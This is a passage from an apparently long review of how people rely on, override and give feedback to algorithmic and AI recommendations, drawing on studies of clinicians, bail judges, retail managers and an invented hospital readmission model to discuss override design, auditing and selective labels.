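People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, chosen so that high-certainty verdicts were right as often as low-certainty ones. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. If a hospital's patients change and nobody rechecks the risk scores, a confidence display could mislead nurses in the same way.

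### Showing the evidence

Evidence lets people check a recommendation without relying on the model's own explanation, but only if they look at the evidence. In earlier studies, few people clicked on links to sources. Warren and colleagues put the two documents behind each verdict in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Written explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. People opened all the documents 55% and 57% of the time in the groups that received one, compared with 83% in the group that didn't.

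Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but chose to "do more research" on more than a quarter of the right ones. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped them tell the difference.

Showing evidence can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it drew on. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, saw the system's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and the system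 was right, physicians switched to the system's answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it and in 34% if they thought none did. But when the physician was right and the system was wrong, they kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported the system's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

These last numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign good and bad passages at random, so harder questions might explain part of the pattern. Still, physicians seem to have mistaken passages on the right topic for passages that proved the answer. A nurse could make the same mistake if the screen listed a patient's three previous admissions beside the flag. The admissions would be real, but the patient might be at low risk now.

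### Deciding first, and waiting

Making people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation forces them to think about the case and gives them something to compare the advice with. This is a "cognitive forcing" design, meaning one that makes people engage with a decision before they can go on. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, and together they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), people also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating.

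Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for people who dislike effortful thinking, who may need help most.

Ghosh and colleagues tried a lighter version on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though people rated it as more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking only the first. The question about assumptions might also help someone reviewing an AutoML agent's plan for building a model notice, for instance, that the plan counts every readmission as preventable.

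Committing to an answer before seeing the recommendation can also make people stick to their own mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis but did little afterward. But *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, reports that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, though physicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

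*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises a further hazard with language models. If the clinician enters a diagnosis first, the model may incorporate it into an answer that appears independent. A hospital using such a model should keep the clinician's first decision out of the model's input.

Some designs delay the recommendation to give people time to think, but people may not use that time. In Tang and Bosch's experiment, students took longest over expert-made features, with a median of about 32 seconds against 23 to 25 for the others, and still accepted slightly more wrong recommendations. They chose their own pace, so this is only indirect evidence about an enforced delay. A 30-second delay on each of the hospital's 1,000 monthly discharges would also take more than eight hours of nursing time a month.

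### Training and incentives

The 20-hour course in Pakistan taught physicians to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. They might have done even worse without the course, but every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Nurses also cannot learn from a general course which patients a particular model gets wrong. The hospital could teach them this by having them practise on old cases with known outcomes, including some of the model's mistakes. This would also counteract the false sense of security that comes from a long run of good advice. Errors should be about as common in the practice cases as in real ones, because a set full of mistakes would teach nurses to reject good recommendations. The training would go out of date whenever the operator replaced the model.

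Marcoccia and colleagues tested incentives by paying people ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where they reminded participants of the payments before every question, participants consulted the model 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. The share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%. People without the model still did far better, getting 27% right under the same payments. The model's advice was almost always wrong, so these experiments could not show whether incentives also make people reject good advice.

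Incentives are harder to design on a ward. Docking a nurse's pay for every missed readmission would encourage nurses to enrol every patient, but the support programme has limited places.

### Withholding advice in weak cases

An operator can also withhold the model's recommendations in cases where they are likely to be wrong. In the film experiments, which are an extreme case, people without the model were right about three times as often as people with it. Ordinary models are rarely that bad, and withholding their recommendations also removes those that would have corrected a person's mistake. Withholding helps only for groups of cases in which people do better alone than with the recommendations.

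The operator has to identify these groups beforehand, and a cautious rule can withhold a model's answers much of the time. Chanda and colleagues tested a system that checked, before answering, whether it had found enough relevant text. The check passed for only 45.5% of the 4,855 questions in the main set. A version that withheld the other answers would have left physicians without its help on more than half of the questions.

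Dividing the work between people and AI looks promising. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when each handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. That association is exploratory, and giving a nurse the difficult patients is only one way to divide the work.

The hospital's screen shows either a flag or nothing, so a nurse would read withheld advice as a sign of low risk. The screen needs a third state to show that advice has been withheld. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used the message "No advice available" in an experiment with eight financial decisions. It varied whether people received advice in the first six and measured whether they accepted it in the last two. A hospital should likewise check how withholding advice affects nurses' responses to the remaining flags, because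 they might treat those flags as specially vetted, or lose trust in a model that often gives no advice.

### Following a model that is better than oneself

A nurse who is right 75% of the time has good reason to follow a model that is right 85% of the time. Some over-reliance can therefore result from a sensible policy, which makes several of the experiments above less alarming. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to their model could not be sensible delegation, because it was nearly always wrong. But participants could not have known that, and three stronger models were frequently right on all but the hardest question. On the other hand, small payments improved accuracy without giving anybody new information, so people must have had some grounds for doubt that they were not using.

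The dermatology results change more. The table below compares the physicians' results with those they would have achieved by always taking the system's answer, for the 219 decisions in which only the system or only the physician was right at first.

| Physician's view of the passages | Only system right | Only physician right | Physician right in the end | Right by always following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
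| At least one supports the answer | 121 | 23 | 101 | 121 |
| None supports the answer | 50 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 171 | 48 | 141 | 171 |

Even when physicians saw no support in the passages, the system was right twice as often as they were. They lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the acceptance of bad advice, which may well be more dangerous in a clinic, but rejecting good advice was much more common.

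Pooled results show the same loss in performance. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when the AI alone did better than people alone, the two together did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In the 171 results that allow the comparison, *AutoAnalysis* also finds that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations on average.

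When people alone were better than the AI, however, the 2024 analysis found that the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In one experiment, an AI classified 73% of bird images correctly, people classified 81% correctly, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

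In the worked example, when the nurse and the model disagreed, the odds were two to one that the model was right. A reason for holding firm was therefore worth acting on only if it was more than twice as likely to arise when the model was wrong as when it was right, and the nurse's reasons did not meet that threshold.

A nurse who knows a fact the model lacks may be better able to spot a wrong recommendation. For example, if the nurse learns that a patient's only carer has just gone into hospital, and the model's data has no column for carers, the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for this patient. General scepticism would not help, because it arises equally often whether the model is right or wrong. The model's accuracy may also have changed since it was measured, and following the model stops being sensible if its accuracy has dropped below the nurse's.

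The hospital could also have the nurse and the model decide separately, with a second nurse deciding the cases where they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses this arrangement. In the worked example, the first nurse and the model agree correctly on 650 patients. If the second nurse decides 75% of the 300 disputed cases correctly, the total rises to 875 correct decisions, compared with 850 for the model alone and 840 for the nurse taking its advice. This requires 300 extra decisions, and the 75% may be optimistic. The second nurse has to be right in more than two thirds of the disputed cases to improve on the model, but the first nurse was right in only a third of them, and a colleague with the same training may well make the same mistakes.

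## Letting people override, and learning from when they do

The nurse in the invented hospital can ignore any flag without giving a reason. Other organisations make it harder to override a recommendation, for example by asking for a reason or a supervisor's approval. This choice affects how often people override, whether they do so in the right cases, and what the operator can learn afterwards. The field evidence comes from risk scores, pricing software and similar tools, and none of the studies examines models built with AutoML separately.

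### Ways to arrange an override

| Arrangement | At the hospital | What a departure costs the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The nurse sees the flag and decides whether to enrol the patient | Nothing |
| Changeable default | The software enrols flagged patients unless the nurse cancels | A click, if the nurse notices in time |
| Stated reason | The nurse can cancel after giving a reason | A minute, and a record with a name on it |
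| Second reviewer | A ward manager has to approve the cancellation | A wait, and perhaps an argument |

People may be hard to sway when a model only advises them. At a selective American university, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application and could use it as they liked. Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 of these applications in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They built two models with the same features but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave more than 70% of applicants different scores. Officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random, and applicants who were shown with the higher of their two scores were not meaningfully more likely to get in.

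This is reassuring for an operator that often rebuilds its model, because a new AutoML run can change individual scores in the same way. But the officers may have paid little attention to the scores. Every application had one, so the experiment cannot show what difference a score made.

An explicit recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compares Kentucky bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges by reducing their liability for mistakes. A nurse who follows the flag has the same protection if the patient comes back.

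Operators can learn from the reasons people give for an override, but they learn little if the list of reasons is badly designed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an American bail system in which pretrial officers can note aggravating factors that the algorithm ignores. Officers do so in about 10% of cases, and in nearly 8% of all cases the factor is a perceived threat to the community. When one broad reason covers most of the entries, the operator learns little about what the officers knew.

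Requiring a supervisor's approval does not necessarily stop people from overriding a recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide which calls reporting child maltreatment to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that screeners investigated only 66% of these calls.

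Reviewers can also end up enforcing the model's mistakes. The law article *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised American immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers rejected its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore show the reviewer the patient's record before showing them the model's flag.

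### Rationing overrides, or forbidding them

An operator could also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who may depart from a standard rule only a fixed number of times. The caseworker should override when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. Suppose the nurse has two patients and one override left. An override would achieve nothing for half of all patients and would prevent an average of 0.2 readmissions per patient for the rest. Saving the override for the second patient would therefore prevent 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 readmissions on average, so the nurse should use it on the first only if it would prevent more than that.

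If the support programme became twice as effective, every gain and the threshold would double, so the nurse would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions. The number of overrides therefore does not measure how much good they do, even if the nurse is perfectly sensible. The nurse should override early if most gains are similar, but wait for the most important cases if a few matter enormously.

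Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit parts of this model. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it came free, and overrode most on Mondays and early in the financial year. But staffing and intake schedules could produce the same calendar pattern. The researchers also had to infer the standard rule from the records, so some apparent overrides may have followed a rule they missed. An override budget also has a drawback on a hospital ward, where a nurse who had used it up would have to act on a flag that was plainly wrong.

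Some operators would rather make recommendations binding. Amazon has tested software that assigns warehouse staff to tasks, but managers kept working around it. They complained that it pulled workers away from areas that needed them and ignored individual strengths, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes internal documents in which Amazon argues that it cannot measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its assignments, and names enforcement as its goal for 2026. Amazon disputes the story's premise and says the test is a small pilot in which managers keep the final decision.

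The documents are partly right, because nobody can observe the results of a staffing plan that managers ignore. But Amazon could enforce the plans on randomly chosen shifts and leave managers free to override them on the others. Permanent enforcement might even make the data worse, since the same documents describe managers altering time records to hide staff hours. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools likewise moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation.

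### When overriding helps

People are useful when they can see that the data are wrong. In Allegheny County, a software fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so screeners saw wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 calls. Screeners investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all calls with that mark. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

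Investigators later opened cases for more than half of the calls that screeners passed on despite a mistakenly low score, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners seem to have spotted real risk. They could still look up the records behind the score, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Nurses who started work after the flags were introduced might not do as well. The screeners also missed many errors, since they sent most of the wrongly marked calls for investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, though, because the recalculated score is only a prediction.

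People can also add information that the model lacks, especially when it has little history to learn from. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profit overall, but that the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but could make them worse when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. By analogy, nurses may deserve more freedom in the first months after the hospital introduces a new kind of operation.

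Two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando show how much overrides can vary within one company. Zalando's algorithm sets a price for each product in each country, and category managers can lower it. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked these price cuts at random without telling the managers.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
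|---|---|---|
| Products | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Overrides tested | The half with the worst predicted effect on profit margin | All of them |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on products with overrides | Profit up 237%, revenue down 60% | No clear change in profit, revenue down 38% |

The 237% probably reflects a small starting figure, because half of these products would have made a loss on average and the other half a profit. In the second experiment, blocking the overrides with above-median predictions reduced profit. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm could not account for, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it. Both experiments were too short to show the cost of stock left unsold at the end of a season, which discounts are partly meant to avoid.

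### When overriding does harm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, based on the predicted risk that they would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which was 18% of all recommendations. Their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points (15%) compared with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

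About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. All the judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The equivalent for a nurse would be enrolling every patient for a week after one came back in an ambulance.

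Overrides can also be harsher for some groups than others. Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the study, the gap widened because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants and because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more. The difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

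Discretion can also reduce disparities in some settings. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues which found that Allegheny County screeners narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% the algorithm alone would have produced. An operator therefore has to use its own records to measure how overrides affect different groups, and should count harsh and lenient overrides separately.

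Habit is a third source of bad overrides. In 2010, the fashion retailer Zara introduced software to recommend clearance prices, which had raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven clearance campaigns and found that managers still followed their old rule of thumb, which focused on how quickly stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the shops, the probability that managers departed from the recommendation rose by 2.3% with each extra week needed to clear the stock. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who put off orders when the software recommended ordering and rushed to order when it didn't.

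### Why field studies and experiments seem to disagree

In many of the laboratory experiments described earlier, people accepted too much bad advice, but in the field, judges and merchants more often seem to reject good advice. Part of the difference arises because researchers who study over-reliance deliberately include many wrong recommendations, such as three of the six that physicians saw in Pakistan. Organisations tend to adopt models that are usually right, so an override in the field is more likely to be a mistake.

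The invented nurse shows how strong this effect can be. As before, the nurse switches to the model's answer in 75% of disagreements where the model is right and keeps their own answer in 40% of those where it is wrong. Suppose the nurse does the same in an experiment that reverses the odds.

| Right decisions in 300 disagreements | Ward: model right in 200 | Experiment: model right in 100 |
|---|---|---|
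| Always following the model | 200 | 100 |
| The nurse | 190 | 155 |
| Never following the model | 100 | 200 |

The nurse behaves identically on the ward and in the experiment, but a field researcher would report too much overriding and a laboratory researcher would report over-reliance. The reports differ because the hospital would do better if the nurse never overrode the model on the ward, while in the experiment the nurse would do better by ignoring it.

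Studies also measure compliance in different ways, which adds to the confusion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, 70% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because the 70% includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges the same tool had little overall effect on their decisions.

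Judicial elections offer a partial test of whether higher stakes make people more careful with advice, and the results do not support that idea. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Together with the Kentucky results, this suggests that accountability pushes people towards whichever decision is easiest to defend. A hospital that investigates every missed readmission but never an unnecessary place could expect its nurses to accept nearly every flag and add patients of their own.

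Experience explains some of the contrast. Zara's managers had an old method to fall back on, which most participants in experiments lack. Long use also gives people time to see a model fail. Judges in Virginia used risk scores less over time, according to research by Stevenson and Doleac that Lee and colleagues summarise. But the better and worse bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had similar years of experience. One reason may be that judges never find out how the people they detained would have behaved, so they can't learn from mistaken detentions.

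The effect of workload also varies. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each additional price to set was associated with a 6.8% rise in the probability of overriding. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to override less when they had more prices to set.

Finally, some overrides only look like errors because people in the field have aims that the model doesn't account for. The Virginia judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. This is a mistake if the only goal is to prevent reoffending, but judges may legitimately consider a defendant's youth when sentencing. Allegheny County's screeners had to weigh recent investigations and limited staff as well as risk. Laboratory experiments usually avoid this problem by giving participants a single correct answer.

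### Auditing overrides

The operator cannot assess a nurse's overrides just by counting readmissions among the patients who went without a place. A nurse who hands out places generously will see few readmissions among the rest, even with poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues solved the equivalent problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If several nurses share the hospital's discharges, an analyst would take these steps to audit one nurse.

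1. Find the share of patients whom the nurse sent home without a place, say 75%, and the share of those who returned, say 8%.
2. Set the model's cut-off so that it would also leave 75% of patients without a place. The present cut-off already does this, since it leaves 750 of 1,000 patients unflagged.
3. Estimate how many of the unflagged patients would return if none had a place. The records do not show this directly, because the nurses enrolled some of them. But suppose that nurses who left 80% of unflagged patients without a place saw 5.1% of those patients return, and nurses who left 90% without one saw 5.9% return. Extending the line to 100% gives 6.7%.
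4. Subtract the model's rate from the nurse's. Here the difference is 8 − 6.7 = 1.3 percentage points, so the nurse's overrides did harm.

For a nurse who gave 30% of patients a place, the analyst would lower the cut-off until the model flagged 300 patients, then repeat the estimate.

The comparison assumes that chance decides which patients each nurse sees. Angelova and colleagues checked that judges working at similar times received similar defendants. If the hospital gave its most difficult patients to its best nurse, that nurse would look worse than the others. A rota that assigns patients regardless of their condition would make the audit much more reliable.

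The audit also assumes that nurses are trying to prevent readmissions. A nurse who gives places to patients with exhausted carers may have a good reason, but the audit counts those choices as errors. Angelova and colleagues could make a similar assumption because bail law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also got similar results when they counted missed court dates and new arrests separately.

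Step 3 needs some nurses who leave nearly all unflagged patients without a place, or the line has to extend too far beyond the data. The estimate matters a great deal. When Angelova and colleagues instead filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. (The next section returns to missing outcomes.)

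The programme's limited places create a further difficulty for the hospital. If one nurse fills the programme on Monday, a colleague may have to refuse a suitable patient on Friday, and the refusal would count against the colleague in the audit. To avoid this, the analyst could compare nurses only on days when places were available.

Even with 37,855 cases, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably estimate each judge's performance, so they reported the shares of judges who did better and worse than the algorithm. With 12,000 discharges a year, the hospital might learn whether its nurses' overrides help overall, but it should not use the results to rank or discipline individual nurses.

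### Acting on the results

If an audit finds harmful overrides, the operator can block or review only the worst instead of banning all overrides. Zalando's experiments suggest doing this by predicting the quality of each override. A hospital could send those with the lowest predicted quality to a ward manager and let the rest through. The filter might wrongly penalise overrides based on facts the model lacks, because its predictions come from the same kind of data as the model. The hospital should therefore let a random sample of low-rated overrides through and check how they turn out.

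Changing the screen may be enough when people override out of habit. Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the software was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. It then added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret. With both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. The hospital's nurses see only a flag. An equivalent for them might be to show how many readmissions a place in the programme would be expected to prevent, next to the average for patients already in it.

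Sometimes the operator should change the model instead. At Alibaba, warehouse workers departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) distinguishes departures based on information the algorithm lacked from those caused by the complexity of the instructions. The researchers built a new algorithm that accounted for these departures and randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. Among the packages they targeted, the new version reduced the share that workers switched to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

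The hospital could do the same with its nurses' reasons. If several nurses refuse places because patients are moving into residential care, the analyst can add a column for that to the data. If they keep cancelling because the record shows the wrong discharge date, somebody should fix the date before retraining the model.

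## Collecting feedback from users and knowing what it means

When a nurse gives a reason for an override, the analyst learns something specific, but most of what the hospital can record is harder to interpret. Explicit feedback is a judgement that people give on purpose, implicit feedback is a judgement that the operator infers from people's behaviour, and outcomes are what happened later.

| Signal | At the hospital | Who supplies it | When it arrives | How it misleads |
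|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | A nurse marks a flag as wrong | Nurses who choose to respond | Within minutes, if at all | It shows an opinion, and the nurses who respond may be unusual |
| Implicit feedback | A nurse enrols a flagged patient or refuses a place | Every nurse, with no extra work | At once | The nurse may have acted without judging the flag |
| Later outcome | The patient returns or stays well | Hospital records | After weeks | It shows only the result of the option the nurse chose |

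Outcomes are closest to what the hospital cares about, but they come late and are incomplete. If the hospital counts readmissions within 30 days, it discharges another 1,000 patients before it knows how the first 1,000 fared. It may also mistake a patient who goes to a different hospital for one who stayed well.

Implicit feedback is plentiful, but a model may not learn much from it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations. They tested whether a model improves more when it learns what users wanted, such as a clarification, and not only whether they were satisfied. It did on short questions, but not on longer, more complex ones.

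### When acceptance counts as correctness

An accepted recommendation may have been correct, or just good enough, as when a nurse enrols a doubtful case because a place is free. It may also have gone unchecked. If the software enrols flagged patients unless a nurse cancels, a recommendation may count as accepted only because the nurse was busy.

The earlier example of the nurse shows what happens when an operator treats acceptance as proof that a recommendation was correct. The nurse saw 1,000 recommendations, of which 850 were correct.

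| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Rejected | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

If the hospital counts every accepted recommendation as correct, the model appears to be 91% accurate instead of 85%, and the hospital records 110 of the model's 150 errors as correct. The rejections are even less reliable, since 50 of the 90 rejected recommendations were good advice.

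Suppose the analyst now uses the nurse's final decisions as labels, the answers a model learns to predict. The AutoML software compares two candidates on these labels. One is an exact copy of the old model, and the other is right about every patient. The copy scores 91%, because the nurse followed the old model that often. The perfect model scores 84%, because the nurse was right about only 840 patients. Software that picks the highest score would therefore keep the old model. If the nurse had accepted every recommendation, the copy would have scored 100%.

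*Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Some of them saw a language model's suggested labels, and their answers moved strongly towards those suggestions. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Grading the model against their answers instead of unassisted ones raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Subjective questions leave more room for influence than readmissions do, so the hospital's figure might rise less.

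*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that domain experts corrected some of a model's mistakes but also took less initiative. The paper warns that when users over-rely on a model, retraining can make the model more confident in its wrong answers.

Such errors can build up over several updates. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records and a model that predicted deaths. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the next round of training data recorded the patient as having died. This was meant to represent patients who die because a wrong prediction led doctors to stop treating them, but the data would look the same if software copied accepted predictions into the label column. The next section covers advice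 that changes outcomes.

The false-positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicted death, started at 20% and rose with each update. The researchers reset the cut-off every time to hold the rate at 20% on the data they had collected, but it still rose because those data now contained false deaths. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable, so an operator that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise. When the simulated clinicians trusted the model less, the false-positive rate rose more slowly.

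### Outcomes that nobody sees

Training on outcomes avoids copying the nurse's opinion, but the hospital sees only the outcome of the option the nurse chose. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Bail courts have the same problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant's release can depend on two decisions, because the judge sets the bail and the defendant then pays it or doesn't.

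For the hospital, the missing label is whether a patient who got a place would have returned without one. If the nurses follow every flag, the 750 unflagged patients go home without a place, and 50 of them (6.7%) return. The true rate without help is 20%, so a model trained only on these patients would underestimate the risk. It would also have no examples of the patients the old model scored highest.

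*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how badly this can go. A model has one adjustable number and accepts cases that score zero or higher. Once that number is positive, the model accepts only one type of case, and all cases of that type turn out well. Retraining on the accepted cases pushes the number to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no bad outcomes.

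The same gap makes it hard to test a replacement. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions people want to improve. If a new model would not flag 30 patients who are currently enrolled, the hospital has no record of how such patients fare when they are not enrolled.

Refused flags fill part of the gap, but a nurse who follows every flag leaves no refusals to learn from. In one of two scenarios simulated in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), clinicians' over-reliance delayed the discovery that a model was getting worse.

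### When the system stays silent

Feedback is also incomplete when a system offers help only sometimes. Users reject poor suggestions, but when the system stays silent, nobody reports whether help was needed. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help without waiting for a request, calls this selective feedback. An assistant that learns only from rejections can therefore improve its record by making fewer suggestions. The hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its model only by how nurses respond to flags, because the 50 returning patients the model missed would never count against it.

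In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to address this with Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. Coco learns from whether users engage with its offers or dismiss them. It also searches past activity for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation or getting stuck, and treats its silence at those moments as a mistake.

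Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. But the score counted a missed opportunity only if the user asked Coco for help directly, so it probably left many out. The study also had no comparison group using an assistant that didn't adapt. On a benchmark with simulated users, adaptation raised the share of needs that one model detected from 17% to 49%, but false alarms rose from 5% to 25%. The researchers call this increase slight, but it seems large for software that interrupts people at work.

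The hospital can search its records more easily than Coco can, since it eventually learns which unflagged patients came back. It still has to check those patients deliberately, because nurses' clicks won't identify them.

### Filling in the missing answers

The most direct correction is random exploration, sometimes choosing an option by chance to see how it turns out. Suppose the nurses would otherwise follow every flag, but the hospital holds a lottery that leaves one flagged patient in ten without a place. In an average month, 25 flagged patients miss out and 15 of them are readmitted. The programme would have prevented half of those readmissions, so the lottery causes seven or eight extra readmissions a month.

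Adding these 25 patients to the 750 unflagged ones would give 65 readmissions among 775 patients, or 8.4%, but this rate would be wrong because flagged patients are far too rare in the combined data. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each case by one over the probability of observing it. A flagged patient had a one-in-ten chance of going without a place and so counts ten times, while an unflagged patient counts once.

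(15 × 10 + 50 × 1) ÷ (25 × 10 + 750 × 1) = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

On average, this gives the true rate. A single month is less reliable, because chance typically moves the 15 up or down by two or three, and the weighting multiplies that error by ten. A video service can use the same method with the probability of showing each video. A click on a video that the viewer had a one-in-fifty chance of seeing counts fifty times. As Tang and colleagues note, the operator has to store these probabilities when it shows the videos.

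Without a lottery, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the nurses' past decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions for a precise answer. The first is overlap, meaning that every type of patient has some chance of going without a place. The second is that labels are missing at random given the recorded data, meaning that among patients with the same records, the nurse's choice is unrelated to who would return.

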